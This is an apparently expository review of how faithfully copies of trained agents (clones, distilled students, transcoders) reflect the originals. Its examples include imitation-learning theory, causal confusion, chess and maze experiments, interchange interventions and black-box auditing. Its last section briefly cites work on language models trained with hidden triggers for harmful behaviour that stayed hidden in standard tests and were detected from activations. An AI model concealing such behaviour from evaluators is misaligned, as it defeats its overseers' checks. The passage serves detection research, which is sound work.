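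The guarantee improves because the researcher can now measure the error rate $\varepsilon$ on the states the copy reaches. Let $u$ be the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the agent takes over immediately afterwards. The copy then loses at most $uT\varepsilon$ reward compared with the agent. If the agent can recover from any mistake with a loss of at most 3, a copy with an error rate of 0.001 loses at most 0.3 over 100 steps. If one mistake can ruin the whole episode, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before.

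Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human driver as the expert. An ordinary clone did not improve with more recorded laps, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The ordinary clone often got stuck against obstacles, a situation missing from its training data. With DAgger, the copy learned to free itself and travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a full length of about 4,200 to 4,300.

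DAgger suits an artificial agent because the agent can supply an action for any state, and VIPER already uses it to train decision trees. It has two complications when the aim is explanation. If the agent has a memory, that memory must contain what the agent would remember after following the copy's path, or the labels will be wrong. A small copy may also use some of its capacity on states the agent never visits, and so match the agent less well on the states that the agent visits.

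### When the length of the task stops mattering

More recent theory is more favourable to ordinary cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses clones trained with the logarithmic loss, the standard penalty for behavioural cloning. It considers the chance that the copy and the agent disagree at least once in an episode, instead of the error rate per step. Both follow the same path until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control. The copy can lose reward only in episodes with a disagreement, and then it loses at most $R$, the largest possible total reward.

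They then showed that this chance shrinks as the number of recorded episodes $n$ grows, regardless of how long the episodes are. For a deterministic agent, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{lost reward} \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, the copy loses at most about 8.5% of $R$, whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000.

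The length can still matter through $R$, and it matters more if the agent chooses at random. The table shows how many recorded episodes a copy needs for a given accuracy, if it uses the same weights at every step:

| Agent | Total reward has a fixed maximum | Reward of up to 1 at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | independent of $T$ | proportional to $T$ |
| Chooses at random | independent of $T$ | proportional to $T^2$ in the worst case |

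DAgger cannot remove the $T^2$ in the last cell, because Foster and colleagues proved that the $T^2$ applies to every imitation method, including those that query the expert. The number is proportional to $T$ instead if a single deviation does little harm.

These results are compatible with Ross and Bagnell's, because their bound gives the worst outcome for a known error rate per step, while Foster and colleagues bound how often an episode contains any error. The newer bound also assumes that some setting of the copy's weights reproduces the agent's policy exactly. A copy that is too small or lacks the agent's memory may not meet this condition. As the theory predicts, the clones' loss of reward did not grow with task length in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Foster and colleagues still think it likely that cloning is sometimes unstable in practice and that querying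 the expert sometimes helps, for reasons the existing theory does not capture.

### Predicting without taking control

This drift does not occur when the copy only predicts and the agent chooses every action, because a wrong prediction then has no effect on the next observation. At 99.9% agreement, we should expect 0.1 wrong predictions per 100 steps. Much of the literature on compounding errors therefore concerns copies that replace the agent, and a copy that does poorly in that role may still explain the agent well.

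The drift returns if the copy forecasts several steps ahead, because it must then predict each action from a situation its own earlier predictions produced. It can also return if the copy's inputs include its own past predictions instead of the agent's real past actions. Ross and colleagues measured a mild version of this in handwriting recognition, where a classifier used its guess at one letter to help read the next. The classifier was 83.6% accurate when trained with the correct previous letter and 85.5% accurate when trained with DAgger.

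### The brake light

A copy can predict the agent's actions perfectly in the situations the agent encountered and still have learned the wrong reason for them. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training loss, but only the network that can't see the dashboard drives well on the road. The network that sees the dashboard drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only after it brakes.

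As with the copycat policy at the red light, new recordings of the same driver would hardly expose the error, because the copy would miss only the moment when braking starts. The copy may therefore predict braking well enough, at least until the brake light's bulb fails. But it gives a false explanation, since the driver brakes for pedestrians and not for the brake light. Somebody can test this by switching the brake light on while the road is clear and checking whether the driver brakes.

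De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in two control tasks and three Atari games by giving some clones one extra piece of information, the expert's previous action. In the games, this appeared as a small number on the screen. Clones with and without it had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations, and all reached almost zero error on held-out data. But those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, the clones with the extra information had a lower validation loss but earned less reward.

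They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2019) in which clones drove a car in the video game GTA V, with or without a record of the car's past positions:

| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions needed | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The numbers of interventions and collisions varied widely, but every measure of driving supports the same conclusion, which is the opposite of the one the validation score supports.

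A clone that uses such information to repeat the previous action has the copycat problem, which Wen and colleagues later analysed. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls it the latching problem and attributes it to a hidden common influence. For example, a hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which turns on the brake light. If the clone cannot see the hazard clearly, the light is its best sign of the hazard.

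De Haan and colleagues proposed a way to find which inputs influence the expert. With $n$ inputs, there are $2^n$ possible combinations. They trained one network to imitate the expert with random subsets of the inputs hidden, so that it could act on any combination. To find the right combination, they either asked the expert what it would do in states where the network's actions differed most between combinations, or had the network perform the task with different combinations and compared the rewards.

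Both approaches, querying the expert and comparing rewards, identified the true causes in the two control tasks, but only comparing rewards worked in the Atari games. That is a drawback for explanation, because comparing rewards finds the inputs that a good player should use. If an agent had the bad habit of reacting to the number on the screen, this approach would tend to discard the number as irrelevant.

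A copy can also generalise differently because it is simpler than the original. Friedman and colleagues (2023) studied simplified versions of trained networks that matched the originals on familiar data but diverged from them on new data.

### Chess positions outside the records

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) measured how agreement changes with the kind of situation. They trained a 270-million-parameter network on the ChessBench data to predict Stockfish's best move. Before training, they removed every position where a player has more pieces of one kind than at the start of the game, such as three white queens, or has two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, and they made up 0.43% of the data.

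The table compares the network's moves with those of Stockfish 17 on familiar and unfamiliar positions. "Shuffled start" means the pieces behind the pawns begin in a different order. Chess960 is an established variant of this kind, with some restrictions on the order. The last row covers artificial boards with up to four rooks and fifteen knights.

| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
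|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Too many pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Shuffled start, Chess960 | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Shuffled start, any order | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

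The copy's ability to play legal moves carries over to unfamiliar boards much better than its agreement with Stockfish does. It was not given the rules or restricted to legal moves, yet it moved legally in more than 96% of positions in every new set except the artificial one. All four of its illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles involved a piece that could not move without exposing its own king. Such a piece was on the board in 342 puzzles, so the copy usually followed even this rule.

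The fall in agreement is harder to interpret. Two strong players should agree on a puzzle, which usually has only one good move, but they may differ on an opening position, which has several. The training labels also came from an older version of Stockfish with very little time per move. On 100 ordinary positions, Stockfish 17 matched those labels only 63% of the time, so even a perfect copy of the labels would agree with it only about that often. This makes the copy's 56.3% look much better. Mészáros and colleagues do not report this limit for the unfamiliar positions. Without it, we can't tell how much of the fall from 56.3% to about 30% comes from the copy and how much from differences between the two versions of Stockfish.

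In the Chess960 starting positions, the copy moved the d-pawn or c-pawn two squares forward (d2–d4 or c2–c4) 72% of the time, compared with 28% for Stockfish. These are common openings in ordinary chess, and the copy apparently keeps playing them when the pieces behind the pawns have changed places. The copy matched Stockfish's move in 22.7% of the positions, modestly better than the 15.6% that a predictor would match by always answering d2–d4.

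The copy's results in whole games also fell. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it won 61% of the available points in standard chess and 36% in Chess960. In Horde, a variant where White has 36 pawns and no king, it won 15% against versions of a related engine. But on the website Lichess, its Chess960 rating was about the same as its standard rating. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on memorised openings, so their play suffers as much as the copy's when the pieces start elsewhere.

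### The maze agent and the cheese

Recordings can also leave it unclear what an agent is heading for. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. In most of these mazes, an agent heading for the cheese makes nearly the same moves as one heading for the corner. As in the corridor example, a copy could match the recorded actions by following either rule.

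When the cheese lay elsewhere, the agent followed neither rule consistently. In some mazes it went to the cheese, in others it went towards the top-right corner instead, and in a few it reached neither. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square, which they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs.

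They then tried to predict the outcome from the layout of the maze, using logistic regression. Three features had stable effects:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger. Together, the features predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, which means about 38% fewer errors than always predicting that the agent reaches the cheese. This predictor is in effect a tiny copy of the agent that predicts one decision per maze, and its accuracy shows that the agent's choice depends partly on the layout.

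The straight-line distance to the cheese is the most surprising of the three, because walls block the straight line and an agent that planned its route well would need only the number of steps. Mini and colleagues take the feature's predictive value as a sign that visible closeness to the cheese attracts the agent. The evidence is modest, because leaving this feature out lowers accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, while leaving out the distance between the cheese and the corner lowers it to 75.9%. The researchers are also cautious about cause and effect, since the distances are correlated with one another.

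Mini and colleagues next examined the activations about halfway through the network, which form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. In 11 of the channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent used these channels, the researchers replaced their values with those from a different maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the action mainly through the position of the cheese, though they seem to carry some other information.

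Changing one of the 32,768 activations at this point in the network often sent the agent to a chosen part of the maze. The edit failed in some places and was least effective far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, which suggests that other parts of the network track the cheese too.

The researchers also recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference from the activations made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, often as if it could not see the cheese. Adding the difference did not have the opposite effect. A similar edit made the agent more likely to head for the corner, and the researchers could apply both edits at once.

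These edits show that the agent computes the position of the cheese and uses it to choose its actions. The regression alone could not show this, because the layout statistics only show which mazes the agent solves. A copy trained only in the original mazes might learn to head for the corner and never represent the cheese. It could still score well on held-out mazes of the same kind, but its actions would differ from the agent's as soon as the cheese was moved.

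### Choosing new situations to test

The researcher can start by listing the features that always occur together in the recordings, then construct situations that separate them and run both the agent and the copy there. In the maze, this means moving the cheese away from the corner, and in the car, switching on the brake light without braking. Changing one feature at a time is best, because if the agent and the copy disagree after several changes at once, the cause will be unclear.

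When it isn't obvious which features to separate, a researcher can train several copies with different random starting weights or different inputs and look for situations where they disagree. De Haan and colleagues used this disagreement to decide which states to show the expert. Querying these states is efficient because at least one of the copies must be predicting the agent's action incorrectly. The method misses any error that all the copies share.

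The other situations to test depend on what the copy is for. If the copy will run on its own or forecast many steps ahead, the test should include states that the copy reaches through its own actions. If people will use it to predict the agent in a new setting, the test should include that setting. Each kind of situation needs its own score, because an average over all the unfamiliar sets would hide differences like the one in the chess results, between 67.7% on puzzles and 2% on the artificial boards. Each score also needs its own baseline and ceiling, since both can change with the situation.

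Rare behaviour is a harder problem. If an agent does something in one episode out of 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 recorded episodes contain no example of it. Recording more episodes makes an example more likely, but it doesn't help if the behaviour depends on a condition that never occurs in the recordings, as when the cheese always lies in the corner. Many policies then fit the recordings equally well, as in the corridor, and a copy that matches the agent under the missing condition does so by luck.

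Even a few recorded examples of a behaviour may have little effect on training. If the behaviour takes up ten steps in a million, a copy that ignores it completely loses only 0.001 percentage points of agreement. The researcher can give those steps more weight, but only after noticing them. A researcher with access to the agent can also create the conditions for the behaviour deliberately and record what happens, as Mini and colleagues did by moving the cheese. A researcher who has only old recordings should limit any claim about the agent to the situations those recordings cover.

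## When do findings about the copy hold for the agent?

Stronger claims about the agent need more demanding comparisons with the copy, and more access to the agent:

| Comparison | What the researcher needs | What a close match supports |
|---|---|---|
| Same actions | recordings of the agent | predictions of the agent in similar situations |
| Same response to changed inputs | the ability to run the agent on chosen inputs | claims about which inputs the agent's choice depends on |
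| Same effect of matched internal changes | the activations of both networks, and a proposal for which parts correspond | claims about intermediate values the agent computes |

A match supports these claims only for the kinds of situation and change that the researcher tried. A copy can do well on a demanding comparison and badly on an easier one, so it is worth running every comparison that the researcher's access to the agent allows. Suppose a copy's log odds for stopping the lift are always 2 higher than the agent's. Any change to the input then shifts both log odds by the same amount, so the copy matches the agent perfectly on how they respond to changes. But whenever the agent's log odds are between −2 and 0, the agent carries on and the copy stops.

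### Deleting one sentence at a time

Chlenski and colleagues, who work at Meta, compared their eleven language models on 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a benchmark in which each prompt contains a passage and a true-or-false question about it. A model $M$'s preference on prompt $x$ is its log odds:

$$\ell_M(x) = \log P_M(\text{true}\mid x) - \log P_M(\text{false}\mid x)$$

The shift after deleting sentence $i$, which may also come from the instructions or the question, is

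$$\Delta\ell_M(x,i) = \ell_M(x) - \ell_M(x_{\setminus i})$$

If deleting a sentence lowers the log odds from 3 to −1, the shift is 4, and the sentence was supporting "true". For two models $S$ and $T$, the two measures of agreement are

$$F_{\text{pred}} = r^2(\ell_S, \ell_T) \qquad F_{\text{attr}} = r^2(\Delta\ell_S, \Delta\ell_T)$$

Across all 55 pairs of models, the median agreement on shifts was 0.451, and random variation explains very little of the disagreement. Some hosted models give slightly different outputs when rerun, but even with this noise, the noisiest pair could have reached an agreement of 0.913.

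Two models can also agree on shifts without responding to the content of a sentence. Chlenski and colleagues shuffled the shifts among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts with the same correct answer and the same model answers, and an agreement of 0.175 remained. This remaining agreement came from deleting the question, which moves both models away from the answers they gave. For passage sentences alone, agreement was 0.404 before shuffling and only 0.017 after, so the models do share some of their dependence on the evidence.

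The result depends heavily on the kind of change. Deleting single words gave a median of 0.168, and replacing the instructions on a harder benchmark gave a mean of about 0.09. A copy that responds like the agent when an object moves may therefore respond differently when the object disappears. Deletions can also create inputs unlike any the network trained on, so for a game-playing agent, moving an object to another plausible place is usually a fairer test than blanking out part of the screen.

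### Agreement that comes from being right

Two models can appear to agree closely on preferences just because both are usually right. Suppose each model's log odds average +4 on questions whose answer is "true" and −4 on the rest, with equal numbers of each. Within each group, the two models' log odds vary independently with a standard deviation of 2. Their $r^2$ within each group is therefore zero, so once we know the correct answer, one model's confidence doesn't help predict the other's. Over all questions, however, the covariance is 16 and each variance is 20, so $r^2$ is $(16/20)^2$, or 0.64.

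The shifts avoid most of this problem, because subtracting one log odds from another cancels an offset that all questions with the same answer share. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated both measurements within groups of questions:

| Questions | Preferences (median $r^2$) | Shifts (median $r^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
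| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Grouping the questions by their correct answer sharply lowers agreement on preferences but barely changes agreement on shifts. The order reverses in the last two rows, but these rows include only questions where both log odds have the same sign, and that restriction alone can lower $r^2$. A researcher could likewise group an agent's test states by the agent's action and compare log odds within each group.

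Agreement on preferences is still useful for choosing among candidates. Ranking the 55 pairs by it gave almost the same order as ranking them by agreement on shifts, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

$r^2$ ignores scale, offset and sign, so it would still be 1 if a copy's shifts were all half as large as the agent's, or all in the opposite direction. That is acceptable for comparing unrelated models, whose log odds have different scales, but a copy should reproduce the agent's actual shifts. The average difference between the two sets of shifts would be a better score for a copy.

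Attention patterns were very similar across the open models but barely predicted these shifts. One reason is that attention is never negative, whereas a sentence can shift the answer in either direction. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored direction, attention explained about 20% of the variation in the size of the shifts, and about 14% for passage sentences.

Similarly, in the networks' last layer, the models largely agreed on how far a deletion moved the activations (0.843) but much less on how closely that movement lined up with the direction that determines the answer (0.201).

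None of these models is a copy of another, so the figures apply to an agent and its copy only by analogy. A copy might agree more closely with its agent, because it learns from the agent's choices, including its mistakes. With distillation, it also learns from the agent's confidence.

### Swapping a value inside a network

Even if a copy agrees with the agent on every possible input, it may compute its actions differently. Suppose a delivery robot has to travel $a$ units to a customer and then $b$ units to a charger, and its battery lasts for $c$ units. The robot sets off if $a+b \le c$ and recharges first otherwise. The agent adds $a$ and $b$ to get the length of the trip, then compares that with $c$. The copy subtracts $a$ from $c$ to get the charge left at the customer's door, then compares that with $b$. They choose the same action for all inputs, so we can't tell them apart by changing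 the inputs and comparing their actions.

An interchange intervention can. Geiger, Lu and colleagues used it to test hypotheses about what a network computes, in a framework they set out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The researcher takes an internal value from one run, the source, and inserts it into another, the base:

1. Run the agent on the source input $a=5$, $b=7$, $c=20$, and record the trip length, 12.
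2. Run it on the base input $a=3$, $b=4$, $c=10$. The trip length is 7, and the robot sets off.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the 7 with 12. Since 12 is more than 10, the robot now recharges.

The robot would set off on either the source or the base input alone. It recharges only because the swap combines the source's trip length with the base's battery, as we would expect if the agent uses the trip length. In the copy, the internal value is 15 for the source and 7 for the base. Because $b$ is 4, the robot still sets off when 15 replaces 7.

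To state the hypothesis precisely, the researcher writes a small causal model $C$ with a variable $T$ for the trip length, and picks the activations $H$ in the network $N$ that are supposed to hold it. In the version given in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), the two must agree for every base input $b$ and source input $s$:

$$N_{H\leftarrow H(s)}(b) = C_{T\leftarrow T(s)}(b)$$

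Trained networks rarely satisfy such a condition exactly, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes how to measure an approximate match. The measure, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of tested pairs for which the two outputs agree.

This accuracy needs a baseline. If $a$ and $b$ are each 1 or 2, and $c$ is 2, 3 or 4, there are 12 inputs and 144 pairs. If somebody wrongly took the copy's internal value to be the trip length, the swaps would still produce the expected action in 88 of the 144 pairs, or 61%. Pairs in which the swap should change the action are the most informative.

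In a real network, the researcher also has to find the activations that hold the value. These may be spread over many units, and *Causal Abstraction* includes a version of the intervention that first converts the activations into a different set of variables. If a swap fails, the hypothesis may be wrong, or the researcher may have swapped the wrong activations. Mini and colleagues ran this kind of experiment when they replaced the values in the maze agent's cheese channels with values from another maze.

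A researcher can compare an agent with its copy by making corresponding swaps in both networks and measuring how far apart their output probabilities are. *CAuSE* (2025), a method for explaining classifiers in words, uses the KL divergence between these outputs as a training loss. This requires assuming that parts of one network correspond to parts of the other, which is a hypothesis about the mechanism. If swapping trip lengths had the same effect in two robots, we could conclude that both compute a trip length, but not that they add the distances in the same way.

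### Training a copy on counterfactuals

A copy can also be trained on changed inputs. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, did this for networks that predict a star rating from the text of a restaurant review. They wanted to know how a rating would change if, for example, the service had been bad. Nobody can observe what the same customer would have written in that case, so they used approximations. Their data set contained 2,299 original reviews and versions that people had edited to change what the text said about food, service, noise or ambience, for 15,089 texts in total.

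The copy $P$ learns to match the original network $N$ on ordinary reviews, as in distillation. In one version it also learns from a second loss, where $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(N(x'),\; P_{H\leftarrow H(s)}(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a review that praises the service, $x'$ is the same review edited to criticise it, and $s$ is a different review that also criticises the service. As the copy reads $x$, the researchers replace its activations $H$, which they reserved for service, with those from its run on $s$. The copy then has to predict the original network's rating of $x'$. Since the swapped activations are the only sign that the service was bad, training pushes information about service into $H$. A simpler version of the copy receives a marker in its input that names the change.

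Wu and colleagues measured each copy's error as the distance between the predicted and actual change in the network's output scores. For a network based on the language model BERT, the best earlier explanation method had an error of 0.74. Both versions of the copy had an error of 0.45 when trained on human edits. When trained instead on pairs of existing reviews that differed in one respect, the simpler version had an error of 0.63. An older method that received the same human edits improved only from 0.74 to 0.73, so more data alone doesn't explain the copies' lower error.

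These results show that the copy can predict how the original network responds to changed inputs. They are weaker evidence about the original's mechanism, because the method swaps internal values only inside the copy and compares the effect with the original's response to an edited text. The researchers chose where the copy would store information about service, and the original may store it elsewhere or not in one place. Each copy also started from the original's architecture and weights, so it may have inherited some internal similarity.

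The copies also predicted changes in their own behavior better than changes in the original's. For a smaller recurrent network, the version with swaps had an error of 0.54 when used to explain the original and 0.42 when used to explain itself. A user who relied on the copy's internals would therefore be studying a system that differs measurably from the original.

Wu and colleagues also tried a method that needs no copy. They had GPT-3 write the edited review and then ran the original network on it. This method was generally slightly worse than the best copy when human edits were available, but for the recurrent network it had an error of 0.49, compared with 0.54 for the version with swaps. Direct tests should be even easier with an agent in a simulator, where a researcher can move one object and leave everything else unchanged.

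### Training a copy to share a circuit

Ordinary students may reorganise their teacher's circuit, as Haskins and Adams found with DistilGPT2, so one could train the student on the circuit directly. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the teacher and models with 1 and 3 billion parameters as students. One task was to remember which object was in which box, and the other was to work out where a character believes an object is. Earlier research had studied how such models perform both tasks.

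The method pairs attention heads in the student with heads in the teacher and rewards each pair for organising the inputs alike. To compare two heads, it records how similar each head's activations are for every pair of inputs in a batch, then compares the two tables of similarities. The resulting score, called centred kernel alignment (CKA), is 1 if the tables match up to scale. With $\lambda$ as a weight, the full loss is

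$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_{\text{pairs}}(1-\text{CKA})$$

The table gives task accuracy for the larger student:

| Training | Objects in boxes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's answers and whole-layer similarity | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's answers and paired heads | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Teacher's answers and randomly paired heads | 0.63 | 0.49 |
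| (Teacher) | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Pairing heads at random made the student worse than it was before training, so the choice of pairs clearly matters. But higher accuracy doesn't establish that the student uses the teacher's mechanism. Wadhwa and colleagues recognised this and examined the smaller student's internals on new prompts from the box task:

| Measure | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on answers and paired heads |
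|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of paired heads (CKA) | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation of the heads' causal effects | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The rise in CKA is unsurprising because the student was trained directly to increase it, so the other two measures are better evidence. The attention measure covers three heads whose partners in the teacher retrieve the object from the text. To compare causal effects, the researchers patched the heads in both models and checked whether the most important heads in the student were paired with the most important heads in the teacher. The correlation of 0.55 suggests that part of the mechanism transferred, in one student on one task.

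They also report that 18 of the student's 20 most influential heads belonged to the trained circuit, compared with 16 after training on answers alone. But all 20 belonged to it before any training, so this measure doesn't show that anything came from the teacher.

The rule for pairing heads is fairly crude. It scores each head by how much accuracy drops when that head is disabled, but it measures both models' drops from the student's starting accuracy. That shared starting value cancels out when the drops are compared, so each student head is paired with the teacher head whose removal leaves the two models with the most similar accuracy. If removing a head takes the student from 0.72 to 0.65, its partner could be a head whose removal takes the teacher from 0.85 to 0.65, although the second drop is almost three times as large. Even two heads with equal drops might do entirely different jobs.

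Circuit distillation requires the teacher's weights, a known circuit and a student that can already do the task to some extent. It may produce a smaller model whose workings researchers partly understand, but they have to discover the agent's mechanism before they can train a copy to share it.

### Stand-ins for single layers

Researchers can also copy a network one layer at a time, as Lin and colleagues did with the chess network. One kind of copy, a transcoder, learns to reproduce a layer's output from the same input with only a few units active at once. A layer-by-layer copy has to match the original at every layer it replaces, so it is more constrained than a clone that only has to match the final action. However, it can still compute a layer's output differently from the original.

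Suppose a layer in a game-playing network receives two numbers, $x_1$ for a wall ahead and $x_2$ for an enemy nearby. It has one unit for each and passes both on unchanged, as the vector $(x_1,x_2)$. In the training data, both numbers are always 0 or 1. The following transcoder gives the correct output for all four combinations:

$$t(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)\,(1,0) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)\,(0,1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)\,(1,1)$$

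The transcoder's three units detect a wall without an enemy, an enemy without a wall, and both together. The layer has no unit for the combination, but training can favour a transcoder that does. A common penalty for keeping few units active multiplies each unit's activation by the length of its output vector and adds up the results. When both the wall and the enemy are present, this penalty is $1+1=2$ for a transcoder with the layer's own two units and $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, for the three-unit transcoder. For the other inputs, the two transcoders have the same penalty.

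Someone studying this transcoder would wrongly conclude that the layer detects the combination of a wall and an enemy. When both are present, switching off the layer's wall unit leaves the enemy signal in place. In the transcoder, only the combination unit is active, and switching it off removes both signals. The transcoder also fails on intermediate values. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 0.5, the layer outputs $(0.5,0.5)$ and the transcoder outputs $(0,0)$. Small changes to the input would also expose the difference. Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.1 when $x_2$ is 1 changes the layer's output by $(0.1,0)$ and the transcoder's by $(0.2,0.1)$.

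In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the proxy fidelity problem. An interpretable stand-in may contain features and circuits that the original lacks, and may miss mechanisms that the original has. In their example, a safety check that finds no "deception circuits" in the stand-in would give little evidence about whether the original can deceive.

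It is easier to catch a feature that only the stand-in has than one it lacks. When researchers find a feature in the stand-in, they can change the corresponding activations in the original and see whether the expected effect follows, as Lin and colleagues did. If the stand-in lacks a feature, they don't know to look for it in the original. Barez and colleagues suggest using interchange interventions both to test stand-ins and to train more faithful ones. They also propose looking for a mathematical limit on how much the internal computations can differ when a stand-in reconstructs the original to a given accuracy. Any such limit would need further assumptions, because in the example with the wall and the enemy, the stand-in reconstructs the original perfectly on the training data but uses a different computation.

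### What an auditor can learn from inputs and outputs

An outside auditor who can run an agent but cannot see its weights or activations can still compare the agent's actions and responses to changed inputs with the copy's. Both measures that Chlenski and colleagues define need only the probabilities of the possible answers. If the auditor can see only the chosen action, they can estimate the probabilities by running the agent repeatedly on the same input, or record whether changing the input changes the action.

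An auditor studying the copy cannot find out whether the delivery robot adds the two distances or subtracts one from the battery charge, because both programs behave identically. The auditor can say that a longer route to the charger makes the robot recharge sooner, but the evidence doesn't establish that the robot computes the length of the trip. Even a complete study of the copy's internals would not change this.

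To find out how the agent responds to a changed input, the auditor can often run the agent itself instead of relying on the copy. The copy is most useful when running the agent is slow, expensive or dangerous. The auditor can then use the copy to search through many situations, and run the agent only in those where the copy predicts an unusual action.

Chlenski and colleagues also found a way to judge when a substitute's explanation is likely to apply. They used an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, to predict which sentence in a passage most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where Qwen's answer depended most strongly on a single sentence, the two models had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the remaining prompts. Within that top third, guessing would be right 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question was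 right 63% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help identify the prompts where the two models agreed on the sentence.

The method worked badly when a hosted model gave a wrong answer and Qwen gave the right one, which is where an auditor would need it most. In these cases, the two models' most influential sentences matched only 40% to 49% of the time, even in Qwen's top third.

An agent hosted by someone else may also change during the audit. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical outputs in five repeated runs, but its shifts correlated at only 0.925 with those from a run about two months earlier. Chlenski and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in the hosted model. An auditor should therefore save a set of test inputs and rerun them before applying old findings about a copy to the current agent.

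### When to study the agent directly

A researcher who can change activations inside the agent can often do without a copy. To show that an internal finding about the copy holds for the agent, they would have to make the matching change in the agent and observe its effect, which would already give them a direct finding about the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues, for example, worked out how the Sokoban agent builds its plans by examining the agent's own memory and weights.

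A copy can still save work by narrowing down what researchers look for in the agent. A tiny recurrent network may reveal a rule simple enough to write down, and a transcoder may yield a short list of features in a layer with thousands of units. Researchers can then test the rule or features on the agent. If the test succeeds, the conclusion no longer depends on how closely the copy matched the agent.

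Some questions need neither a copy nor a study of the agent's internals. An operator who only wants to know whether a lift ever leaves the top floor unserved during a normal working day can test this most directly by running the agent through many simulated days. Barez and colleagues ask more generally whether anyone would need to understand a system's mechanism if its safety could be guaranteed another way. They report no consensus, but expect internal analysis to remain important in the near term because it can reveal failures that behavioural tests miss.

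Their example is a language model with a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. They cite work from 2024 in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models whose harmful behaviour stayed hidden in standard tests, and MacDiarmid and colleagues then detected it from the models' activations. A copy trained on recordings without the trigger would have no examples of the harmful behaviour to learn from. In this case, a researcher with access to the original's activations would do better to examine them than to study the copy.
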